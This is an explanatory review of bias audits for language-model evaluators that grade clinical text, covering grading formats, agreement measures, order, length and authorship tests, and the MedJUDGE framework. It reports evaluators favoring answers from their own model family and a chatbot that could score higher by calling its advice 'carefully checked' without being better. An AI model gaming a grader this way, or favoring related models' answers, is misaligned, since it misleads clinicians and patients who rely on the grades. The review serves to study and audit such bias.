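# Bias audits for clinical language-model evaluators: which tests to run, what should block deployment, and what small subgroups can show

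## What a clinical language-model evaluator does and how it can be biased

A clinical language-model evaluator is a large language model that grades medical text, usually text written by another language model, called the evaluated system. The text may be a summary of a patient's record, a discharge letter, or a chatbot's reply to a question about a healing wound. The evaluator receives the text with a question or a list of criteria and returns a score, a preference or a verdict. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". An evaluator is biased when its grades are consistently too high or too low because of something that should not affect them, such as the length of an answer or the patient's race, or when its grades are less accurate for one group of patients than for another. A bias audit is a set of tests for these errors.

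Evaluators spread because doctors do not have time to read everything that medical language models write. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an evaluator graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. In another study it cites, clinicians needed 1,618 hours to check 13,290 statements from hospital notes. Older automatic measures are also fast, but they mostly compare a text's wording with that of a reference answer, and a summary with one wrong dose can match the reference almost perfectly. Research on evaluators has grown quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

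### The three grading formats

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six evaluators in the three formats now in common use, using German hospital documents. An invented case shows how the formats differ. A 70-year-old woman is going home after pneumonia, and the system being evaluated has omitted the penicillin allergy in her record from her discharge summary.

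| Format | What the evaluator receives | Question | Verdict | Result of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The summary | How succinct is it, from 1 to 5? | 4 | Quality looks higher or lower than it is |
| Pairwise | The summary and a rival version | Which is better organized? | The rival version | The hospital picks the worse system |
| Pass-or-fail | The summary, the record and a definition of an error | Does it contain an error that could harm the patient? | Yes, the allergy is missing | Harmful text gets through, or staff face false alarms |

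The same summary can correctly earn 4 out of 5 for brevity and fail the safety check. An evaluator's success in one format is also weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Pakull and colleagues found that evaluators close to expert level in one format fell short in others, although each format used different documents, which may explain part of the gap.

Many medical benchmarks compute a pointwise score from pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a list of physician-written criteria for each conversation. Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors, and the evaluator decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible positive points, as described in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues,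 2026). With criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, an answer that meets only the first scores 10/15, or 0.67. If the evaluator wrongly decides that the answer also contains the error worth −8, the score falls to 2/15, or 0.13.

### Where the grades go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of these evaluators. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) ranked nine models on 35 sets of medical tasks. A jury of three language models graded the answers for the 13 sets that call for free text, and the results feed a public leaderboard that hospitals and developers can consult. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 41,180 separate criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written overviews that Google shows for medical searches.

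Hospitals can also use evaluators to check notes and patient messages. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which a model checked each visit note for internal contradictions about the patient's age, gender or affected body part. At the Mayo Clinic, Collaco, Wood and colleagues built an evaluator for an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery (*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, 2026). They propose using it to screen large numbers of conversations and pass the doubtful ones to physicians.

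Some software components act as evaluators without being called evaluators. A safety filter that blocks a chatbot's reply has evaluated that reply, and a program that ranks documents before a model reads them has evaluated the documents. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls such components hidden judges. None of the 49 studies in the review identified or audited one.

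Grades can also serve as reward signals in training. The evaluator scores candidate answers, and training makes the evaluated system more likely to produce high-scoring ones. Any bias in the grades then becomes part of the system and remains after the evaluator is no longer used. Only three of the 49 studies used grades this way. One of them, on health communication in Vietnamese, used about 337,000 pairs of answers, and no human expert validated the evaluator.

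### How researchers measure agreement with doctors

To check an evaluator, researchers need a reference label, which is the verdict of clinicians on the same text. At the Mayo Clinic, two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician where necessary. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used three senior physicians. It compared each of them with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. This design gives a score for each of the three physicians as well as for the evaluator.

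The results of Collaco and colleagues serve well as a worked example. Their 1,285 exchanges, sorted by whether the assistant responded correctly, fall into four cells:

| | Physicians: acceptable | Physicians: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 878 | 35 |
| Evaluator rejects | 50 | 322 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that the evaluator accepts, here 878 of 928, or 94.6 percent. Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable answers that it rejects, 322 of 357, or 90.2 percent. In most clinical uses specificity matters more for safety, because it reflects how many unacceptable answers the evaluator accepts, here the 35 in the upper right cell.

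Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the evaluator and the physicians gave the same verdict, which here is 1,200 of 1,285, or 93.4 percent. When most answers are good, raw agreement makes any evaluator look better than it is. A program that accepted everything would agree with the physicians 72.2 percent of the time and catch no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts, from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. Chance agreement here is 59.4 percent, so kappa is (0.934 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594), or about 0.84. The program that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. The correction can be large. Li, Li and colleagues cite a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of only 0.59.

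A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far an estimate might be off because the sample was limited. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion p from n cases, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 357 unacceptable answers, the interval for specificity runs from 87.1 to 93.3 percent. In 33 of those cases, the assistant had engaged with a question outside its remit. The evaluator put 28 of the 33 (84.9 percent) in the same category as the physicians did, with an interval of 72.6 to 97.1 percent. Both intervals may be too narrow because the exchanges came from only 112 patients, and Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for repeated exchanges with the same patient.

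Work based on HealthBench often uses another measure, macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of cases in which the evaluator and the physicians both gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times either gave it, counting shared cases twice. At the Mayo Clinic, F1 was 0.954 for "acceptable" and 0.883 for "unacceptable". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, about 0.92. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, both verdicts count equally, however rare one of them is.

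### Why high agreement can hide bias

Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 answers, 900 of them for patients who write in fluent English and 100 for patients who do not. It agrees with the doctors on 864 of the 900 (96 percent) and on 70 of the 100 (70 percent). Overall agreement is 93.4 percent, the same as at the Mayo Clinic, but the error rate is more than seven times as high in the smaller group. Collaco and colleagues report agreement by type of answer, not by patient group, so their figures do not show whether there was a gap of this kind.

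Pooled agreement also gives little indication of the direction of an evaluator's errors. Pakull and colleagues found that one of their better-aligned evaluators rated the succinctness of hospital report summaries an average of 1.31 points higher than experts did on a five-point scale. For most of the six evaluators, disagreements with experts were largest on items where the experts had been unanimous. Disagreement is hardest to justify on those items, but an average could make it look like noise. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that an evaluator that favors its own output could distort comparisons between models even when overall agreement looks high.

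A stable ranking of models does not rule out biased grading either. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models twice, once with HealthBench criteria that were only translated into Japanese and once with criteria that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine. The models stayed in roughly the same order, but 17.7 percent of the verdicts on modified criteria changed, compared with 7.3 percent when the evaluator simply repeated its grading. The translated criteria also gave no credit for some advice that was appropriate in Japan.

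Disagreement among doctors sets a further limit. The table gives published figures for three sets of tasks. The intraclass correlation in the second row measures agreement between numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Measure | Doctor with doctor | Evaluator with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench criteria | Macro-F1 | 0.569–0.730 | 0.572–0.706 |
| MedHELM free text | Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.47 |
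| Statements in hospital notes (VeriFact) | Raw agreement | 66.6–88.5% | 88.8–92.7% |

Hisada and colleagues found similarly limited agreement in Japan, where two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. The VeriFact evaluator could exceed the range of agreement between doctors partly because it was compared with a reference label from several clinicians, which is likely to be steadier than one clinician's opinion.

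Bedi and colleagues have only thin evidence for their claim that their 0.47 is better than the agreement among clinicians. It comes from 56 cases, and the jury's interval (0.10 to 0.69) contains the clinicians' whole interval (0.295 to 0.585). More importantly for an audit, an evaluator can match doctors on such a measure without making the same kind of errors. Two doctors may disagree on a quarter of cases in no particular pattern, while an evaluator that disagrees with them just as often may always mark down the same patients. If the doctors who supply the reference label share the evaluator's bias, that bias will even raise the agreement. An audit therefore needs tests designed to find particular biases.

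### Three different problems

People discussing bias in medical AI often treat three problems as one, although they need different tests. A chatbot that advises patients on pain after surgery can illustrate all three.

If the chatbot recommends weaker pain relief to Black patients than to white patients with the same symptoms, the evaluated system is biased. Researchers can show this without an evaluator by comparing the chatbot's answers for the two groups.

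An evaluator is biased if it gives the same sound chatbot advice a lower grade when the question identifies the patient as Black. To test for this, auditors keep the answer fixed, change only the patient's stated identity, and check whether the grade changes.

An evaluator may also treat every patient alike and still miss bias in the answers it grades. It might give full marks to both the stronger and the weaker pain relief, since each looks reasonable on its own. A pointwise evaluator is especially likely to miss this bias because it grades each answer without comparing it with another. To test for this, researchers have to give the evaluator answers they already know are biased and count how many it flags. An evaluator can pass this test and fail the identity test, or the reverse.

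### How often anyone has tested for bias

The April 2026 review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues is the main source on this question. They searched six databases for studies up to January 2026 and included 49. Thirty-six of the 49 (73.5 percent) reported no bias testing. Three tested whether the order of answers mattered, two tested whether the evaluator favored its own outputs, and one tested whether answer length mattered. No study checked whether grades reflected the severity of an error or stayed stable over time. Thirteen studies involved no human experts. However, the supplementary table behind the figure of 36 counts steps to reduce bias, such as shuffling the order of answers, which is not quite the same as testing for bias.

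The number of studies reported to have tested for demographic bias is inconsistent. The abstract and the main table give one, which the text identifies as MedHELM, but the section on future work refers to the "complete absence" of demographic fairness testing across all 49 studies, and a note in the supplement lists three that assessed fairness. The numbers may differ because those three studies assessed different things. MedHELM is listed because of a benchmark called RaceBias, which appears to test the evaluated models and not the jury that grades them. Another study had its evaluator grade answers for demographic bias, which concerns whether an evaluator notices bias. The third made "cross-group comparisons", apparently between experts and lay people. If this reading is right, possibly none of the 49 studies checked whether an evaluator's grades depend on who the patient is.

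Later work does not change this much. Li, Li and colleagues published a review of 134 studies in May 2026. Agreement with experts was often good where it was reported, between 0.66 and 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median kappa of 0.78 in the 10 that reported kappa. But the review does not count demographic tests, so it gives no figure to compare with the earlier count. Only 8 of the 134 studies used calibration, which here means procedures such as swapping the order of two answers. Of the 24 studies on medical question answering, 4 dealt with bias, robustness or fairness, and some of these used evaluators to study bias in other systems. The audit by Pakull and colleagues, from November 2026, tests evaluators for "identity bias", but this refers to whether the author is human or machine, not to the patient's identity.

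Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose a framework, MedJUDGE, to close these gaps. It first assigns each use of an evaluator to a risk tier. Tier A covers research and teaching, where errors do not reach patients directly. Tier B covers uses that affect patients indirectly and have a mandatory human check, such as quality review of notes. Tier C covers uses that bear directly on care, such as triage or medication alerts. At every tier, the evaluator must first pass three consistency tests, covering answer order, scoring scale and text length, each with a provisional numerical pass mark. The second step tests safety, covering the patient's race, gender and socioeconomic status, the severity of errors, favoritism toward related models, changes in guidelines and differences between specialties. Requirements tighten as the risk rises, and in Tiers B and C any untested critical dimension blocks deployment.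 The framework also requires human experts, monitoring after deployment and an estimate of how errors accumulate when several evaluators work in sequence. For example, if three evaluators are each right 85 percent of the time and err independently, at least one will be wrong in 39 percent of cases. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and its requirements as hypotheses still to be tested in clinical settings.

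## Tests of answer order, format, length and authorship

An evaluator should give an answer the same grade whether it comes first or second, whether the scale has five points or nine, whether it takes 80 words or 120 to make the same points, and whichever model wrote it. Auditors can check this by changing one feature at a time and comparing the verdicts. The MedJUDGE framework has a test for each feature.

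| Feature | MedJUDGE's test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Present the same content in different orders | Less than 5% score variance |
| Format | Grade the same content on different scales, then convert the scores to a common range | Less than 5% variance |
| Length | Correlate score with length among answers of controlled quality | r below 0.2 |
| Authorship | Attribute the same content to different models | None given |

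Li, Akhtar and colleagues call the pass marks starting points rather than validated standards, because no calibration data exist for clinical tasks, and they treat a result of 4 to 6 percent as a reason to investigate further. Their tests don't measure how often the evaluator changes its verdict when given the same input again, and all the other measurements depend on that rate.

### The repeat-run baseline

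A language model picks each word from a range of probable ones, so two runs on the same input can end in different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word and produce the same output, but sometimes the output still varies. This is probably because small rounding differences arise when a server processes many requests together.

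Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much evaluators' verdicts vary at temperature zero. Four evaluators graded the same stored answers ten times on general, non-medical benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent, with two runs disagreeing on only 0.13 percent of verdicts on one benchmark. The figure was between 5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini gave the same verdict every time on most items, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. These changes largely canceled out in Gemini's ranking of models, but they could still affect a hospital that acts on a single verdict about a discharge summary.

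An auditor has to measure the baseline on the audit's own cases, with the prompt and settings that the hospital will use, rather than borrow one from another study. In Ayyagari's pilot, the same Haiku model changed 2.9 percent of its verdicts, about 20 times its rate in the main experiment. The pilot compared two closely related Google models and read the verdict from free text, while the main experiment compared a wider range of models with an old reference model and required the verdict in a fixed format.

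Researchers also define the rate in different ways. Suppose an evaluator picks answer A in eight of ten runs and answer B in two. Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree, here 16 of 45, or 36 percent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the runs that differ from the majority, here two of ten, or 20 percent. Ayyagari's definition suits bias tests better, because a bias test also compares one run with another.

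Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 tasks and found an average rate of 13.6 percent. The rate exceeded 20 percent on more than a quarter of the tasks. This is probably not a pure baseline, because the order of the answers varied randomly between runs. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time.

Medical tasks show a similar spread. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models graded learners' summaries of fictitious patients five times each. The intraclass correlation was at least 0.88 for every model, but Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. The intraclass correlation can stay high while the exact score keeps changing, because it treats a 1 and a 2 as close, but a pass-or-fail decision depends on the exact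 verdict.

An evaluator that gives consistent results across repeated runs is not necessarily accurate. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, the model evaluators had an average kappa of 0.90 with their own earlier runs and 0.22 with human graders.

Suppose an evaluator compares 200 pairs of discharge summaries. When auditors rerun it with nothing changed, 24 verdicts change (12 percent), which is the baseline. When they swap the order, 50 change (25 percent). The effect of order is the difference, 13 percentage points. If the two rates were independent, the 95 percent interval would be 13 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 5 to 21 points. Because both rates come from the same pairs, it is better to resample whole pairs many times and recalculate the difference each time.

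Tests that rewrite an answer need a further control, since any edit can change a verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added harmless irregularities to texts, such as informal fillers. Verdicts changed in about 12 percent of cases for a Llama model and about 2 percent for a GPT model. The local models ran without random sampling, so the edits caused the changes in their verdicts. An auditor who lengthens an answer should therefore also test a neutral edit of similar size, and count only the amount by which the lengthening effect exceeds the neutral edit's effect.

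### Answer order

To test a pairwise evaluator, auditors show it each pair twice, once in each order. A consistent evaluator picks the same text both times. An inconsistent one picks whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. If F is the share of pairs in which it picks the first-placed text both times, and S the share in which it picks the second-placed text both times, then, leaving ties aside:

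- reversal rate = F + S
- slot preference = (F − S) / 2

The slot preference is how far the evaluator's rate of choosing the first-placed text differs from 50 percent. With F at 20 percent and S at 8 percent, the reversal rate is 28 percent and the slot preference is 6 points, so the evaluator picks the first-placed text 56 percent of the time. Random inconsistency raises F and S about equally, which increases the reversal rate but leaves the slot preference near zero, so auditors need both numbers. McNemar's test checks whether F and S differ by more than chance would explain.

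In the largest recent comparison, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 evaluators on general English benchmarks. The slot preference, ignoring its direction, ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also among the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Repeating a comparison in the same order would therefore not have exposed its bias, and a majority vote over those runs would have made the biased verdict look more certain. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, both orders, and a slot preference below 10 points before calling a highly repeatable evaluator reliable.

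Order effects also depend on how difficult the comparison is. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 7.7 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark and 25.3 percent on a harder one. An order test on easy clinical pairs, where one summary is obviously worse, may therefore reveal little about close decisions.

Pointwise evaluators can also have order effects, and 42 of the 49 clinical studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed used pointwise scoring. Order can matter when a prompt contains a list of criteria or several answers to grade separately. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, each prompt contained five answers. Auditors can shuffle the answers or criteria and compare the scores.

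MedJUDGE's limit of "5% score variance" is hard to apply because it could mean several things. Suppose an evaluator scores 100 answers on a scale of 1 to 5, the scores have a variance of 1, and shuffling raises four scores by one point and lowers four others by one point.

| Meaning of the 5 percent limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores that change | 8% | Fail |
| Change in the average score, as a share of the scale | 0% | Pass |
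| Share of the variance in scores due to reordering | 4% | Pass |

The last figure is half the average squared change (0.5 × 0.08), divided by the total variance.

If the limit refers to the share of verdicts that change, an evaluator with no order bias can fail just because its verdicts vary randomly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 5 percent, might fail this way. If the limit refers to the average score, an evaluator can pass because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. A hospital should choose a definition before testing, then report how much more often verdicts change than in the repeat-run baseline and whether scores shift consistently in one direction.

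### Scoring scale, prompt and output format

For the scale test, the evaluator grades the same answers on two scales, and auditors convert both sets of scores to a range from 0 to 1:

converted score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The choice of scales can produce a false alarm. A score of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 converts to 0.50, but no score on a scale from 1 to 10 does, since a 5 converts to 0.44 and a 6 to 0.56. Even a perfectly consistent evaluator would be 5.6 points off, enough to fail a 5 percent limit on that answer. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids the problem because the grades 1 to 5 correspond exactly to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

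Switching from scoring answers to choosing between them can make a bigger difference. In Yagubyan's study, the evaluators' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference overall. Yet the same evaluators regularly picked a winner when they had to compare the answers directly. A pairwise result can therefore suggest a quality difference that the evaluator's own scores barely support.

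A format test should also vary the wording of the prompt. Yagubyan tried an equivalent prompt on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. Pakull and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that added the detailed rules used to train human graders. The rules made pointwise scores less accurate for all six evaluators. Examples of graded texts often helped, but they raised one Qwen model's detection of clinical errors by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 14.8. A hospital that changes its prompt therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if the model stays the same.

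Auditors should also count missing verdicts. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24 percent of one evaluator's responses had no readable verdict, often because the text hit the length limit. Requiring an output format almost eliminated the problem. If such failures are more common with long or complicated records, excluding them would make the evaluator look better than it is.

### Length and other surface features

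A longer clinical answer may contain a warning that a shorter one lacks, so a correlation between length and score does not prove bias. Auditors can hold quality constant by selecting answers that clinicians rated equally. They can also write a short and a long version of each answer, ask clinicians to confirm that the medical content is the same, and compare the two scores.

MedJUDGE requires the correlation (r) between answer length and score to be below 0.2. At r = 0.2, length would explain 4 percent of the variation in scores (0.2² = 0.04). As written, the rule would also pass an evaluator with an r of −0.5, which strongly penalizes long answers. The limit should apply to the absolute value of r.

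An evaluator can also pass by luck when the sample is small. With 100 answers and an observed r of 0.1, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.29, so the true correlation could easily exceed the limit of 0.2. The standard calculation converts r with the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose standard error is 1/√(n − 3). An r of 0.1 becomes 0.1003 and the limit becomes 0.2027, a gap of 0.1024. The upper end of the interval stays below the limit only if 1.96/√(n − 3) is smaller than this gap, which requires about 370 answers.

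| Observed r | Answers needed to keep the 95% interval below 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 168 |
| 0.10 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 1,447 |

Length bias may have become less common. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 evaluators and concluded that it is now a minor problem in ordinary pairwise comparisons. However, they tested only one prompt and no clinical texts. The correlations are also oddly low, since chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 comparisons. Combining the two answer orders may have canceled part of a real effect. A clinical audit therefore still needs its own length test.

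Other surface features can affect scores more. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, changed the framing of answers to 4,500 questions while keeping the factual content fixed. On 500 questions from PubMedQA, a biomedical benchmark, adding a few explanatory phrases raised the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave by 0.10 points out of 10, which is within the margin of error. Adding a statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised them by 1.08 points. A chatbot that routinely describes its advice as carefully checked could therefore score higher without giving better advice.

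No fixed list of tests covers every such feature. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for new ones. A second model rewrites wrong answers, collects the evaluator's explanations when it prefers one of them, and uses those explanations to propose further biases. The method then tests each proposed bias on a separate benchmark. It found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, including a preference for novel information. But it accepted a bias whenever the error rate rose at all, with no allowance for chance or for the effect of rewriting. The method is useful for finding possible biases, which auditors should then test against a proper baseline.

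### The audit of German clinical texts

The study by Pakull and colleagues is the fullest test of these problems on hospital documents. All the material came from one German university hospital.

| Format | Texts | Clinicians' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | 3 or 4 clinicians, 7 criteria |
| Pointwise | 97 summaries of nursing records | At least 4 raters, 10 criteria |
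| Pairwise | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a human and one by a model | 4 clinicians, 5 criteria |
| Pass-or-fail | 710 sections of letters explaining cancer findings to patients | 2 oncologists, who marked errors |

The six evaluators were open-weight models, so a hospital can download them and keep patient data on its own computers. Pakull and colleagues tested each model with a plain prompt, with detailed rules and with graded examples. They also combined three of the models in a majority vote. They ran every evaluation three times.

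When the researchers swapped the order of the discharge summaries, the evaluators reversed between 17 and 34 percent of their verdicts. Some of this was random, since the noisier evaluators had vote variability of 0.17 to 0.25 across the three runs even with the order unchanged. That measure may not be directly comparable with a reversal rate, but it suggests that 17 percent could be mostly noise. The 34 percent came from Google's MedGemma 27B and was not mostly noise, because 32 percent of its verdicts reversed in one direction and only 2 percent in the other, a slot preference of 15 points. MedGemma was the only evaluator with extra medical training, so such training doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will be free of order bias.

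All six evaluators were less accurate when the human-written summary came second. Agreement with the experts fell from 54 to 30 percent for MedGemma, but only from 50 to 48 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every evaluator preferred model-written text. Part of their evidence is that, when the order of the summaries was swapped, evaluators switched from the human's summary to the model's far more often than the reverse. Judging by the accuracy figures, evaluators in these cases chose the human summary when it came first and the model's summary when that came first. A preference for the first position would produce this pattern regardless of who wrote the summaries. The statistical tests on these switches therefore show order bias and do not establish a separate preference for model-written text.

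Other figures from the audit partly support this conclusion. The experts preferred the human summary in 84.6 percent of comparisons and the model's in 7.4 percent, and called the rest ties. Using graded examples, gpt-oss-120b chose the human summary in 66.3 percent and the model's in 33.7 percent. Random errors could explain part of the gap, since they push any evaluator toward an even split. Averaged over both orders, MedGemma agreed with the experts 42 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, which may reflect a real bias toward model-written text. With only 35 pairs, the evidence is not firm.

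The researchers then asked what would change if a hospital replaced its expert panel with a well-performing evaluator.

| Decision | Effect of replacing the panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score category | 57.2% changed | 48.5–64.8% |
| Winner of a comparison | 41.7% changed | 26.9–58.4% |
| Major or critical error | 10% missed | 5–18% |

The change in winners is clearly worse than ordinary disagreement among experts, whose benchmark accuracy was 91 percent. The change in score categories is harder to interpret because replacing the panel with a single clinician would also change many scores. The human benchmark allowed an average difference from the panel of 0.53 points for report summaries and 0.82 for nursing summaries. But the evaluator's errors followed a pattern. It scored accuracy too high, by 0.66 points for reports and 0.56 for nursing summaries, and thoroughness too low,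 by 0.48 and 1.05. It also overrated succinctness, as described earlier. A model that favors longer texts might make errors like these.

The 10 percent miss rate is probably optimistic. It comes from the version with the highest detection rate, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with detailed rules, which the researchers chose and tested on the same data. That version also raised many false alarms. The Qwen model's results differed across runs on about 10 percent of sections, so it may miss an error in one run that it caught in another. MedGemma with detailed rules missed 87 percent of the serious errors. These miss rates don't measure whether an evaluator weighs the severity of the errors it finds.

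The audit also covered only one hospital and no closed commercial models, and some of the larger models ran in compressed form, so it leaves open how the strongest current models would perform. But the results show that a hospital choosing among open models needs to test the exact model, prompt and format it plans to use.

### Authorship and preference for related models

The authorship test keeps the text fixed and changes only the model named as its author. Xu and colleagues put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the same answer. On the biomedical questions, the GPT-2 label lowered Llama's scores by 0.31 points out of 10, while the GPT-4 label raised them by 0.10, too little to distinguish from zero. Across all nine benchmarks, the average effect was −0.38 for the GPT-2 label and about +0.01 for the GPT-4 label. An audit using only prestigious labels would have missed the bias. Labels describing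 the author's social identity also lowered scores.

Removing the label prevents this error, but an evaluator may still favor a familiar style. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 graded replies to patients' messages without access to the clinicians' scores, and gave its highest scores to replies drafted with GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also preferred the GPT-4 drafts to the clinicians' own replies. The models may favor a similar style, or the drafts may have been better. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the models' scores with expert ratings of the same replies.

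The German study of open-response clinical questions tested more directly whether models favor their own answers. Five models answered 3,800 questions, and nine evaluators, including the same five, marked the answers correct or incorrect. For each answer, the researchers compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of evaluators from other model families (lines of development such as GPT or Qwen).

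Four of the five models accepted their own answers more often than the outside evaluators did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons between different models from the same family, the model also accepted the other's answers more often than outside evaluators did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points less often. None of the 95 percent intervals included zero.

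All evaluators graded the same answers, so differences in answer quality cannot explain these gaps, but general leniency can. Suppose a model accepts 70 percent of its own answers and outside evaluators accept 60 percent of them, a gap of 10 points. If the model accepts 55 percent of unrelated models' answers and the other evaluators accept 48 percent, it is 7 points more lenient in general, and only the remaining 3 points suggest a preference for its own work. Auditors should subtract general leniency in this way. They should also check the answers that physicians marked wrong, since accepting a related model's dangerous advice does more harm than being generous to its good advice.

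### Errors that evaluator and evaluated system share

An evaluator that does not favor models from its own family can still miss their mistakes. If two models learned the same outdated dose, one may recommend it and the other approve it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call this shared ignorance. Hiding which model wrote the answer does not prevent these errors, and high agreement between the two models makes them look like good performance.

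The problem could be widespread, because 36 of the 49 studies in their review used GPT models as evaluators, and 27 used no other family. None tested for shared errors by using evaluators with a different design and training data. Auditors can start by having the evaluator's underlying model answer the clinical questions itself, then checking whether the evaluator accepts wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes more often than other wrong answers. Clinicians must supply the reference labels, since another model may make the same mistakes.

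Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend using an evaluator from a different model family. For uses that could affect patients, they recommend panels drawn from several families. They support this with formulas for how errors combine, using an example of three evaluators that are each wrong in 15 percent of cases.

If the evaluators work in sequence and check different things, such as accuracy, medication safety and clarity, one error anywhere may spoil the result. The 39 percent chance of at least one error given earlier comes from the formula for k independent evaluators:

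1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.85³ = 0.386

Related models, however, tend to make errors on the same cases. The correlation r is zero when errors are independent and 1 when the evaluators always err together. The published formula for correlated errors is:

1 − (1 − p)^k × [1 + r × k(k − 1)/2 × p/(1 − p)]

Li, Akhtar and colleagues write that correlation increases the chance of at least one error, but their formula gives a decrease. With r = 0.6, the term in square brackets is 1.318 and the chance falls from 0.386 to 0.191. Correlation does lower the chance, because when errors fall on the same summaries, more summaries are free of errors. But the formula is only an approximation and fails when correlation is high. At r = 1 it gives 0.061, although the chance of at least one error can never be lower than one evaluator's error rate of 0.15.

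If all three evaluators answer the same question and the majority decides, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0574 + 0.0034 = 0.061

The paper gives 0.057, which leaves out the case in which all three are wrong. For correlated errors, it moves the result toward the error rate of a single evaluator:

0.061 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.061) = 0.114

A majority vote reduces errors by about 60 percent if the evaluators are independent, but by only 24 percent if r is 0.6. The second figure assumes that the three evaluators behave as a single evaluator in 60 percent of cases and independently in the rest. Under the same assumption, the chance of at least one error in the sequence would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.386, or 0.244.

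Correlated errors are most dangerous when the evaluators serve as backups for one another, so that a harmful answer gets through only if all three miss it. If each evaluator misses 15 percent of harmful answers and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss one is 0.15³, or 0.3 percent. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.6, the chance is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.0034, or about 9 percent, which is 27 times as high.

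The inputs to these calculations are rough. The error rate of 15 percent rests partly on intraclass correlations, which do not measure how often a verdict is right. The value of 0.6 for r comes from a finding that models agree 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. That describes whether they give the same wrong answer, while r describes whether they are wrong on the same cases. Auditors can measure r directly with clinician-labeled cases. If two evaluators are each wrong on 150 of 1,000 cases and both are wrong on 90, then:

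r = (0.090 − 0.15²) / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.53

With independent errors, they would both be wrong on only about 23 cases.

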